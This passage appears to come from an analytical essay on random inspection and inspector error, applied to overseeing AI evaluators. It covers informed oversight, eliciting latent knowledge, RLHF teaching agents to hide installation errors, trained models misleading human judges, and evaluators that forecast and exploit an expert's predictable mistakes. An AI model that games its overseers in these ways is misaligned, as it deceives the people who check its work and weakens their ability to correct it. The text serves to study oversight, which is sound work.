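This roughly supports the condition with *J*. The experiment compares a penalty that is just large enough with penalties half as effective, so it doesn't show how behaviour changes as *J* falls gradually. It does suggest that employers of risk-averse people should worry more about false alarms than *J* alone would indicate.

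### When another layer still pays

Higher wages eventually make growth unprofitable. The calculation here extends Qian's example and is not a published result. Each supervisor has *s* subordinates and inspects one of them, so *p* is 1/*s* and everyone below the owner earns *s·v/J*. A production worker brings in revenue *P*.

Suppose a firm with *M* production workers adds a layer below them. Those *M* people become supervisors, so the firm loses their revenue of *M·P*. They supervise *s·M* new workers, who bring in *s·M·P* and earn *s·M·(s·v/J)*. Profit changes by

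*s·M·[P·(1 − 1/s) − s·v/J]*,

so the new layer pays if *P·(1 − 1/s)* exceeds *s·v/J*. The number of existing layers doesn't appear in this condition. Random error therefore makes every layer less profitable without bringing back a limit on depth, until *J* falls so low that no further layer pays at all.

With *P* = 50, *v* = 1 and ten subordinates per supervisor, the condition is 45 > 10/*J*, so *J* has to exceed 0.22. A less profitable firm can tolerate much less error. If a production worker brings in only 12, which was enough with perfect inspectors, *J* has to exceed 0.93.

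Smaller teams allow for more error. The condition can also be written as *J > s²·v/((s − 1)·P)*, and *s²/(s − 1)* is smallest when *s* is 2, where it equals 4. At this span, *J* only has to exceed 4*v/P*, or 0.08 if *P* is 50. The table shows the wage bill per production worker in a very tall firm, which has to stay below *P*:

| *J* | Error rates, if α = β | Wage with 10 subordinates | Wage bill per production worker | Wage with 2 subordinates | Wage bill per production worker |
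|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10 | 11.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 16.7 | 18.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 33.3 | 37.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 100 | 111.1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 50% | No wage suffices | – | No wage suffices | – |

These figures ignore the wages the firm saves when inspectors wrongly fail good work. If the two error rates are equal, counting these savings lowers the thresholds from 0.22 to 0.21 and from 0.08 to 0.06.

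Even if an inspector costs nothing, her reports may be too inaccurate to use when the owner has another way of motivating people. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) models two people on a joint project whose success or failure the owner can see. The project always succeeds if both work, and succeeds with probability *r* if one of them shirks. A supervisor reports on each person's effort. Her report is accurate with probability *λ* and otherwise random, so her *J* for each person is *λ*.

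If she is honest, the owner should use her report only when *λ* exceeds *(1 − r)/(1 + 3r)*. Otherwise it is cheaper to ignore it and pay both people for success. If the project succeeds half the time despite one shirker, the threshold is 0.2. If it succeeds only a tenth of the time, the outcome already reveals most shirking, and the threshold is 0.69. So a positive *J* makes inspection possible but not necessarily the best option.

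### A weak inspector at the top

So far, every inspector has had the same *J*. If *J* differs between layers, the wage in each layer depends only on the *J* of the inspectors directly above it. A weak inspector at the top therefore affects wages only in the next layer down, so the added cost is surprisingly small.

Suppose that in the earlier firm with 1,000 production workers and ten subordinates per supervisor, the supervisors are perfect inspectors but the owner's *J* is 0.1. Her ten direct subordinates now each need a wage of 100, which costs an extra 900 in total and raises the wage bill per production worker from 11.10 to 12.00. In the firm with 1,000,000 production workers, the extra cost is still 900, or less than a tenth of a cent per production worker. Weak inspection by the lowest supervisors is much more expensive. If they, rather than the owner, had a *J* of 0.1, every production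 worker would need a wage of 100, and the smaller firm's wage bill would be 101.10 per production worker.

Even if the owner's *J* were 0.01, the larger firm would pay only about one cent more per production worker. This seems encouraging for AI oversight, where the human expert is at the top and the evaluators below may be good at judging one another.

But if the owner cannot tell good inspections from bad at all, no wage will motivate her ten subordinates to inspect. Once they stop inspecting, every layer below them stops working too.

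It is also hard to tell whether an inspector's *J* is above or below zero. To distinguish a *J* of 0.05 from zero with reasonable confidence, one would need to test the inspector on about 800 good pieces and 800 bad ones. Somebody would already have to know which pieces were good, and for the work of a very capable evaluator, there may be nobody who knows.

### How errors pass down a hierarchy of graders

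In practice, an inspector's accuracy depends partly on how hard she works, and therefore on the inspector above her. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) uses this dependence in a scheme for tasks such as having students grade one another's homework. In a flat version, a trusted supervisor checks a random selection of graders herself, but her work grows in proportion to the number of graders. This result is close to an earlier one by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

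The hierarchical version keeps her work constant by arranging the graders in a tree below her. Each grader marks *k* items and doesn't know which one the grader above will also mark. If their answers to the shared item differ, the lower grader receives a penalty *C*. The tree needs no separate inspectors because everyone in it does ordinary grading.

Each grader chooses an error rate *e*. Reducing it takes effort, and each further reduction is harder than the last. With two possible answers, a grader whose superior has an error rate of *e′* disagrees with her with probability

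*e·(1 − e′) + (1 − e)·e′*.

Reducing *e* by a small amount lowers this probability by *1 − 2e′* times that amount. For an inspector who misjudges good and bad work equally often, at rate *e′*, *J* is also *1 − 2e′*. Since the superior checks one item in *k*, the grader's incentive is again the penalty times the chance of inspection times *J*.

Suppose the designer wants all error rates to be below some target *ε*, which has to be less than 50 percent. de Alfaro and colleagues prove that this happens if the supervisor's own error rate is below *ε* and

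*C ≥ m(ε)·k/(1 − 2ε)*,

where *m(ε)* is the effort that a small further reduction in error would take at *ε*, per unit of error removed. The supervisor may therefore make mistakes. The proof goes down the tree one level at a time. Because the supervisor is accurate enough, graders at the first level keep their errors below *ε*, which makes them accurate enough to do the same for the second level. The required penalty doesn't depend on the number of levels.

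They also prove that a smaller penalty isn't always enough. Their proof uses graders for whom *m(e)* = 1/*e*. With ten items each and a target of 10 percent, such graders require a penalty of 125. The table shows the error rates that follow from the formulas in three cases:

| Level | Penalty 125, perfect supervisor | Penalty 125, supervisor wrong 30% of the time | Penalty 75, perfect supervisor |
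|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 13.3% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 10.9% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50% (guessing) |

With the smaller penalty, each level is less accurate than the one above, and everyone from the eleventh level down guesses. This is the kind of control loss Williamson assumed, but here it results from the inspectors' errors.

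The theorem doesn't cover the middle case, because the supervisor's error rate is above the target. The graders recover anyway, since the penalty is high enough to make each level more accurate than the level above. In this example, they recover from any supervisor who is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. Above that, errors grow from level to level until everyone guesses. A designer who could set a separate penalty for the first level could use an even less accurate supervisor.

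Another theorem covers graders who differ in ability. Some may find accuracy so difficult that the penalty cannot bring their errors below *ε*. The others still do good work if the average grader is proficient enough, because they don't know which superior will check them and so respond to the superiors' average accuracy. The scheme can therefore tolerate some incompetent inspectors. This is less reassuring if the inspector at the top is known to be the least competent.

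Graders also need to know their level in the tree. Otherwise, in a large enough crowd, they may all do better by giving the same answer to every question. Most of them would be checked only by others doing the same, and the supervisor would catch very few.

When the answer is a number, such as a grade out of 100, random error does even less harm. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the grader's grade and his superior's. If the superior's errors average out to zero, they add a fixed amount to the expected penalty. The grader cannot change that amount, so he has the same incentive to be accurate as he would under a precise superior. But if her grades are consistently too high, he can lower his penalty by grading too high as well.

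### When the evaluator is better than the inspector

None of these conditions requires the inspector to be better than the person she inspects. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a careful AI evaluator is right 95 percent of the time, and a human expert is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 77 percent of the time, because both are right in 76 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 1 percent (0.05 × 0.2). An evaluator that guesses at random agrees with the expert only 50 percent of the time.

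Careful work therefore increases the chance of agreement by 27 percentage points. If the evaluator loses its reward whenever an inspection finds a disagreement, a reward of 1/(0.1 × 0.27), or about 37, is enough to make care worthwhile in the running example. The evaluator also has no reason to give an answer it thinks is wrong, because the expert is more likely to give whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

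But when they disagree, the evaluator is right 83 percent of the time. Only the evaluator is right in 19 percent of all cases, and only the expert is right in 4 percent. Most penalties therefore fall on correct answers. If the laboratory replaced the evaluator's answers with the expert's, it would introduce almost five mistakes for every one it corrected, and accuracy would drop from 95 to 80 percent. The expert's answers can serve as a trusted report, the standard for rewarding the evaluator, and still be a poor guide to what is true.

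The incentive also depends on what the evaluator would do instead of careful work. A capable system rarely has to guess, and a quick look might give it the right answer 90 percent of the time. It would agree with the expert in 74 percent of cases, only three percentage points less than with careful work. The reward would have to be about 333 to make the extra care worthwhile. In general, the incentive depends on *J* multiplied by the accuracy gained through care, so it can be weak even under a good inspector.

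Judging the evaluator on many verdicts at once reduces the effect of the expert's random errors. Suppose the expert checks 100 verdicts, and the evaluator keeps its reward if the expert agrees with at least 64. A careful evaluator passes more than 99 percent of the time, and one that guesses passes less than 1 percent of the time. The expert's effective *J* for telling these two apart rises from 0.27 to almost 1, but this requires 100 inspections. A cutoff also leaves room for slacking, because an evaluator that guessed on a fifth of the questions would still pass about 96 percent of the time. Rewarding each agreement separately avoids this problem.

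### Random errors in AI training

An AI evaluator doesn't earn a wage, but developers can train it with rewards. In one common method, the model produces several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the checker makes random errors. If *x* is the share of wrong answers, *η* the learning rate and *σ* the spread of the scores, then in their simplest model *x* changes at the rate

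*−η·(J/σ)·x²·(1 − x)²*.

The direction of learning depends only on the sign of *J*. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, training makes no progress, and if it is negative, wrong answers displace the correct ones. In experiments with a small language model trained on Python problems with randomly corrupted scores, accuracy rose or fell as this predicts.

Developers have to train for longer to compensate for a weak checker. Larger rewards would not help, because the method rescales the scores within each group of answers. Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a *J* of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their formulas suggest that the delay grows towards the end of training. The remaining error eventually shrinks with the square of training time if there are no false alarms, but only in proportion to training time if there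 are any.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how models trained with different checker error rates scored on unit tests, which check whether code works. The best average score was 0.89 when the checker made each type of error 5 percent of the time, 0.87 at 30 percent and 0.85 at 40 percent, where *J* is only 0.2. At 50 percent, where *J* is zero, it was still 0.78, so much of the score presumably reflects what the model could already do. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

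It is less clear whether the two errors do equal damage in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, concludes that false passes do more damage than false alarms at the same *J*, the opposite of what the theft experiment found for people. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns that its comparisons do not establish that either error is generally worse.

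Real test suites also make mistakes, mostly by accepting incorrect code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues that such suites still have a *J* well above zero, and it found that the share of wrongly accepted answers did not grow during training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, though, the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the checker's errors and trigger them repeatedly.

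## Inspector errors that the evaluator can predict

An expert's random mistakes weaken the reward for careful work, but an employer can restore it with higher pay or more inspections. Mistakes that the evaluator can predict are more harmful, because the evaluator then earns more by repeating the expert's mistake than by reporting the truth. Higher pay and more inspections strengthen that incentive.

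### When forecasting pays better than honesty

Take again the expert who is right 80 percent of the time and the careful evaluator, right 95 percent of the time, whose honest verdicts match hers in 77 percent of cases. Suppose another evaluator doesn't try to answer the question at all. It forecasts what the expert will say, and 90 percent of its forecasts are right. Either evaluator loses its reward *F* if an inspection finds a disagreement. The honest one can expect to lose 0.23·*p·F* and the forecaster 0.10·*p·F*, so if the two methods cost the same, forecasting is better by

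*p·F·(0.90 − 0.77) = 0.13·p·F*.

With one inspection in ten and the reward of 37 that made care worthwhile before, this advantage is 0.48, almost half the cost of careful work. It is proportional to both *p* and the reward, so doubling either one doubles it. It disappears only when there are no inspections, and then the evaluator has no reason to be careful either.

If the forecaster's misses are unrelated to whether the expert is right, the forecaster is correct only 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A laboratory that replaced the honest evaluator with the forecaster would see agreement with its expert rise from 77 to 90 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 74 percent. Collecting more data doesn't help. If the laboratory tested each evaluator on 100 verdicts and kept the one that agreed with the expert more often, it would keep the forecaster about 99 percent of the time.

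Forecasts this good are possible only if the expert's mistakes follow a pattern. If she misjudged a random fifth of all questions, even an evaluator that always had the correct answer could match her only 80 percent of the time. Suppose instead that one recognisable type of question makes up a fifth of the total, and that she misjudges 90 percent of those questions and 2.5 percent of the rest. She is still right 80 percent of the time, but the same evaluator can now match her 96 percent of the time by giving the wrong answer to questions of that type and the correct answer to all others.

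On any single yes-or-no question, the truth is the better answer as long as the expert is more likely than not to get that question right. An employer therefore has to worry about recognisable kinds of work on which the expert is usually wrong, even if her average *J* is high.

Forecasting may also take more effort than honest work. Suppose honest work takes 1 unit of effort and forecasting takes 2. Honesty beats guessing if *p·F* is at least 3.7, and it beats forecasting if *p·F* is at most 7.7. Between these values, random supervision works as intended. An employer who inspected more often than that would push the evaluator from honesty into forecasting. If forecasting takes less than about 1.5 units, no such range exists. Forecasting is also likely to take less effort over time, because the evaluator learns about the expert from each inspection result it receives.

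### Informed oversight

Alignment researchers call a version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem, a name from a blog post by Paul Christiano. In his original example, an overseer wants an AI system to create original art but cannot distinguish it from plagiarism. Copying is easier than inventing, and she will approve a copy of a good picture. She might be smarter than the system and still be at a disadvantage, because the system has the picture it copied, while she would have to search through every picture ever made to find the original.

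Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, states the problem more formally. Agent A produces an output *y*, and its overseer B rewards it with *B(y)*, her estimate of the output's true value *U(y)*. Her estimate is efficient relative to A if, roughly, A cannot predict whether it will be too high or too low. In that case her errors are random, and A does best by trying to maximise *U*. According to the entry, this efficiency is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A.

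The argument assumes only that the agent's reward depends on the overseer's approval, that the agent has information about its output that she lacks, and that it (or the process that trains it) can find outputs she would judge differently if she had that information. An AI evaluator plausibly meets all three conditions. For instance, it may have skimmed a file that its log lists as read, and the expert sees only the log.

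As with obscure code, the overseer could refuse to approve anything she doesn't understand, but she would then lose actions that work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover. She also can't neatly sort actions by whether she understands them, since almost any action has some consequences she can foresee and others she can't. She could ask for an explanation, but the system's reward would then depend on whether she approves of the explanation, which may be as selective as the action was.

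Saunders's reply in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* is closer to random supervision. He assumes that we can describe a set of possible advice to the overseer, and that at least one piece would let her detect that the agent is concealing something. Advice picked at random from this set will rarely be the right piece, but a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection can still remove the agent's incentive to conceal. Qian's example, where the wage is *v/p*, uses the same trade between probability and stakes.

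Saunders acknowledges that somebody would have to estimate the chance of detection, and that the agent would have to understand the penalty correctly, which may be difficult if it almost never occurs. False alarms are another obstacle, since the penalty deters nothing if honest work incurs it just as often. The overseer therefore needs less competence under the proposal, but she must still be able to recognise concealment when she has the right advice.

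### What is true and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the recordings look fine even though something is wrong. The predictor may contain the information that the cameras are no longer reliable, so the problem becomes how to train a system to report such information.

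Suppose the cameras guard a diamond. The trainers add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple cases in which people can work out the answer. They want the reporter to map the predictor's picture of the world to the human one, which *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up to the report, calls direct translation. But they may get a human simulator, which translates only the observations and fills in the rest as a person who saw them would. Both give the same answers whenever appearances are accurate. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras to hide the theft, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

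Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why better training answers don't guarantee an honest reporter. If the human answers contain mistakes, training favours a reporter that predicts human beliefs, since only that reporter reproduces the mistakes. If they contain none, a reporter that tells the truth fits the data equally well, so the data favour neither. For an expert who inspects AI evaluators, this means that removing every mistake from her sampled verdicts would end the advantage an evaluator gets from predicting them, but would not by itself give an honest evaluator the advantage.

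The seriousness of the tie depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Translating facts the predictor already contains may be easier than imitating a person's reasoning. That seems less reassuring for language models, which get a lot of practice at predicting what people would conclude because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But that writing also contains many true statements, and it is hard to say in advance which kind of reporter training would produce.

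The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors did this work, held a contest for solutions. The center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the cameras show the same thing, so its answers should vary less than a direct translator's. The center's counterexample is a reporter that works out which hidden situations a person would consider possible and picks one at random, using the predictor's internal state as the source of randomness, so that its answers vary a lot but are no guide to the truth.

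Counterexamples of this kind are meant to show what could go wrong. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes the center's plan as solving alignment in the worst case. The argument shows that an AI evaluator's agreement with an expert, on cases the expert can judge, is no evidence that the evaluator isn't a human simulator. It doesn't show that AI evaluators will become human simulators, because a proposal can fail in the worst case and still work on the systems that laboratories actually train.

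### When the inspector sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training AI on human approval. The paper assumes that the person giving feedback sees only some of what the AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best on average given that belief. Earlier theory had assumed that she sees everything.

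In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install a piece of software, and the person sees only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages hidden. If the log doesn't mention the software, she can't tell whether the agent never tried or hid a failure.

These numbers are made up for illustration. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, leaving the software alone 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user will waste time looking for the cause. The person believes a silent log means a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, so she values it at −0.6 on average.

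| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to someone who reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the software alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs it with errors visible | 4 | 4 |
| Installs it with errors hidden | 2 | 4.7 |

Training on her feedback therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would stop favouring hiding only if she suspected a hidden failure at least a third of the time. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example and found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

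The general theorem follows from a short piece of accounting. Let *J*ₒ be how good the agent's behaviour looks on average and *V* how good it really is. (This *J*ₒ has nothing to do with Youden's index.) The difference between them is the average amount by which the person overestimates the behaviour, *E*⁺, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it, *E*⁻:

*J*ₒ *= V + E*⁺ *− E*⁻.

If no behaviour both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *V* than the one that is best, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. The person either overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the overestimation deceptive inflation. They call it overjustification when the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by producing a long log that the user didn't want. The theorem assumes that the same events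 always produce the same observations.

One possible remedy is for the trainers to allow for what the person cannot see. If they know exactly how she forms her beliefs, they can sometimes work out what she actually wants. But if two hidden outcomes always look the same to her, the trainers can learn only their average value to her from her feedback, however much she gives. Lang and colleagues corrected for the person's beliefs in four small simulations and got the best behaviour in three, though they put one of those three down to luck. Even without this correction, a person who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, but an expert inspecting a new evaluator rarely knows that much about it.

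### Human evaluators before and after training

These arguments predict that training on human approval can make people worse at judging an AI system's output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models with seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgments.

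Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for training the question-answering model. One imitated human judgments of the same kind of answer, and the other learned general preferences from a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model using a simple automatic check designed to resemble how people test programs.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False pass rate |
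|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. To make the false pass rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change reflects how convincing the mistakes were. In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training. With a false pass rate of 65.1 percent, their *J* would be positive only if they rejected fewer than 35 percent of the correct answers.

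The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This comparison is probably the most informative part of the study, because it suggests that the decline came from the imperfect reward rather than from training itself.

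The study has limits as a guide to expert inspection. Evaluators had only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, and an expert with a few hours might have caught many of the mistakes. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The rewards also did not come directly from the people who were later misled. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the models had learned to exploit weaknesses that those people shared with others.

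### An inspector who hears the evaluator's explanation

An expert who cannot check a verdict directly will want to hear the reasons for it. Three pieces of work from 2026 are relevant to whether hearing the reasons would help her, although none measured experts inspecting AI verdicts.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled human persuaders changed the opinions of ordinary participants in online surveys. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

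The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

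This suggests that a long explanation can raise an inspector's confidence without raising her accuracy, and that a strict limit on length might be an easy precaution. The limit would not fully protect her, since the limited AI system was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Expertise may help somewhat. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, but both groups were members of the public. Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but this helps little in inspection, where the expert gives her verdict straight after hearing the explanation.

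Political opinions also lack a correct answer, so these results don't translate into a false pass rate. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied decisions with a better and a worse option. Their 120 participants talked to an AI adviser about choices such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. When the adviser had instructions to steer them towards a particular option, they chose it 65.4 percent of the time, even though they had the relevant facts in front of them. Some may have chosen it without the steering, since the figure counts every decision that matched the adviser's goal.

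Private warnings from another AI system reduced this to 30.4 percent. The warnings also caused some false alarms, making participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision when the adviser was honest. Unlike Wen and colleagues, who did not instruct their models to mislead anyone, Wachowiak and colleagues showed what an evaluator with its own goal could do to an inspector. They did not show that training produces such goals.

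Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that it isn't enough for everything the evaluator tells the expert to be true. They study debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and point out that many sets of true arguments can support the same correct conclusion. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can do so with accurate evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider.

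Holland and colleagues study a mathematical model in which a debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. They prove that the debater can tilt every report slightly, according to some hidden fact, and still win almost as often as it would without the tilt. Each tilt conveys very little, but the total grows with the number of steps. With the constants they use, the tilt must stay below 1/2,400 per step, so the effect matters only in very long exchanges. If the judge can also check the average of many recent reports, a persistent tilt becomes much easier to catch, but the judge has more work to do.

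This result concerns how much information a transcript carries, and Holland and colleagues ran no experiment on people. They rely on other research for the idea that selected truths can mislead. The point still applies to inspection, because an expert could correctly pass a verdict and come away from the explanation with a slanted view of, say, which other files are worth checking. *J* counts only whether she judged the verdict correctly, so it would not reflect this damage.

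### Whether the evaluator has to be strategic

A sceptic could argue that the evaluator doesn't need to forecast the inspector's judgments or plan how to please her. Because training keeps whatever passes inspection, verdicts that please her would become more common even if nothing inside the evaluator represented her.

The objection is right about how little is needed, but that makes the problem worse because it removes a condition that might have failed. Suppose a laboratory starts with many copies of an evaluator. Ninety-nine percent judge honestly and match the expert 77 percent of the time. The other 1 percent pass any code with tidy comments, as the expert tends to do, and match her 90 percent of the time. In each round, the laboratory discards the copies that fail an inspection and replaces them with copies of the survivors. If it inspects one verdict from every copy in each round,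 the tidy-comment copies make up half the total after about 30 rounds. If it inspects only one copy in ten, this takes about 350 rounds. More inspection again strengthens the wrong incentive, even though none of these evaluators predicts anything.

Still, it matters which explanation is correct. A habit selected by training should stay fairly stable, so the laboratory can look for it and correct it. An evaluator that predicts what its inspector will believe could exploit mistakes she has never made before, and could change its behaviour as soon as she changed hers.

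One way to distinguish a strategic evaluator from one with a selected habit is to change the inspector without any further training. The laboratory could tell the evaluator that a different expert, whose known weaknesses are the opposite of the first one's, will inspect its next verdicts. A strategic evaluator should adapt at once, while one with a selected habit should keep giving verdicts that the old expert would approve. The laboratory could also announce that it will not inspect some verdicts at all. If the evaluator then gives different and more accurate answers, it already had the right answers and was adjusting its verdicts to the inspector. Researchers might also search the model for separate representations of the right answer and of the expert's likely answer, and check whether altering the second changes the verdict.

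Selection explains the results from Wen and colleagues at least as well as strategy does. Their models misled people whose judgments had played no part in training, but those people probably had much the same weaknesses as everyone else. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have had no deceptive intention to detect, or the detector may have measured the wrong thing.

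None of these tests is conclusive. A strategic evaluator might recognise a test and behave as if it had only a habit. An evaluator trained under many experts could also acquire a different habit for each, and would then appear strategic on the changed-inspector test without any planning. The test could rule this out only if the new expert had a weakness that none of the training experts had.

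## How well expert humans judge the work of strong AI systems

How well random supervision works with a human expert at the top depends on how often she errs and whether her errors follow a pattern. Researchers have only partial answers. Experts can recognise poor AI research on a question they know well, but they often disagree about AI-written proofs and code, and they have missed many faults in answer keys that they wrote or checked. No study seems to have measured both error rates for experts inspecting an AI system that is better at the task than they are.

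Part of the difficulty is that nobody can calculate α and β directly if the expert is the best judge available.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

One way around this is to have several people judge the same pieces and look at how often they agree. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict on each piece. It then estimates how often each judge departs from those answers, and improves the guess by giving more weight to the judges who seem most accurate. These two steps repeat until the estimates of the right answers and of each judge's error rates stop changing.

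A case with three reviewers shows why this can work. Suppose each reviewer misjudges good and bad work equally often, and their mistakes are independent. If reviewers 1 and 2 agree on a share *A₁₂* of the pieces, then *2A₁₂ − 1 = J₁·J₂*. Each pair gives one such equation, and together they imply

*J₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)·(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1)*.

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree 74 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 percent. If all three do better than chance, we can calculate how often each is right without knowing any of the correct answers. *J₁* is 0.8, so the first reviewer is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third.

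Agreement between reviewers is not a reliable guide to their accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the pieces contain a trap, a feature that makes bad work look good or good work look bad. Each reviewer is right 95 percent of the time on ordinary pieces and wrong 95 percent of the time on pieces with traps. They would agree with each other in exactly the same pattern as reviewers who are right 95 percent of the time on every piece, so more data would not distinguish the two cases.

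| | No traps | A fifth of pieces are traps |
|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers agree | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Estimated accuracy of each reviewer | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy of each reviewer | 95% | 77% |
| True *J* of each reviewer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Estimated accuracy of an AI evaluator that is always right | 100% | 80% |

When some questions are traps, which people get wrong together, a perfect AI evaluator appears less accurate than the people it outperforms, because it disagrees with them on those questions. Adding reviewers only brings the majority's accuracy closer to 80 percent. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may well share traps, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained misled people who had played no part in the training.

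Disagreement between experts can be misleading too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a paper on subjective evaluation, argues that researchers should study such disagreement rather than treat it only as a defect in the data. If two editors want different things from an essay, the Dawid-Skene method treats at least one of them as mistaken.

A laboratory could instead plant flaws in work it believes to be good and count how many the expert finds. This would measure her false pass rate for the kinds of flaws somebody has thought of, but an AI evaluator may leave behind other kinds.

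### Faults in answer keys that experts had checked

Benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to test AI models, provide some indirect evidence. Experts write or check the answer keys, and other people sometimes recheck them for mistakes.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians helped create it and that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according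 to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

If errors were already this common in 2024, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the faulty problems. The figure is rough because the benchmark grew in the meantime and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. The gap is still large for problems that specialists had written and other specialists had checked.

The faulty key was still useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that models scored higher on the corrected problems but ranked in much the same order. One would expect this from random error. The answers are very hard to guess, so a wrong answer key rejects correct solutions but almost never accepts incorrect ones. Even if every faulty problem had a wrong answer in the key, *α* would be 0.42 and *β* close to zero. *J* would then be about 0.58, which is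 enough to tell a good model from a worse one.

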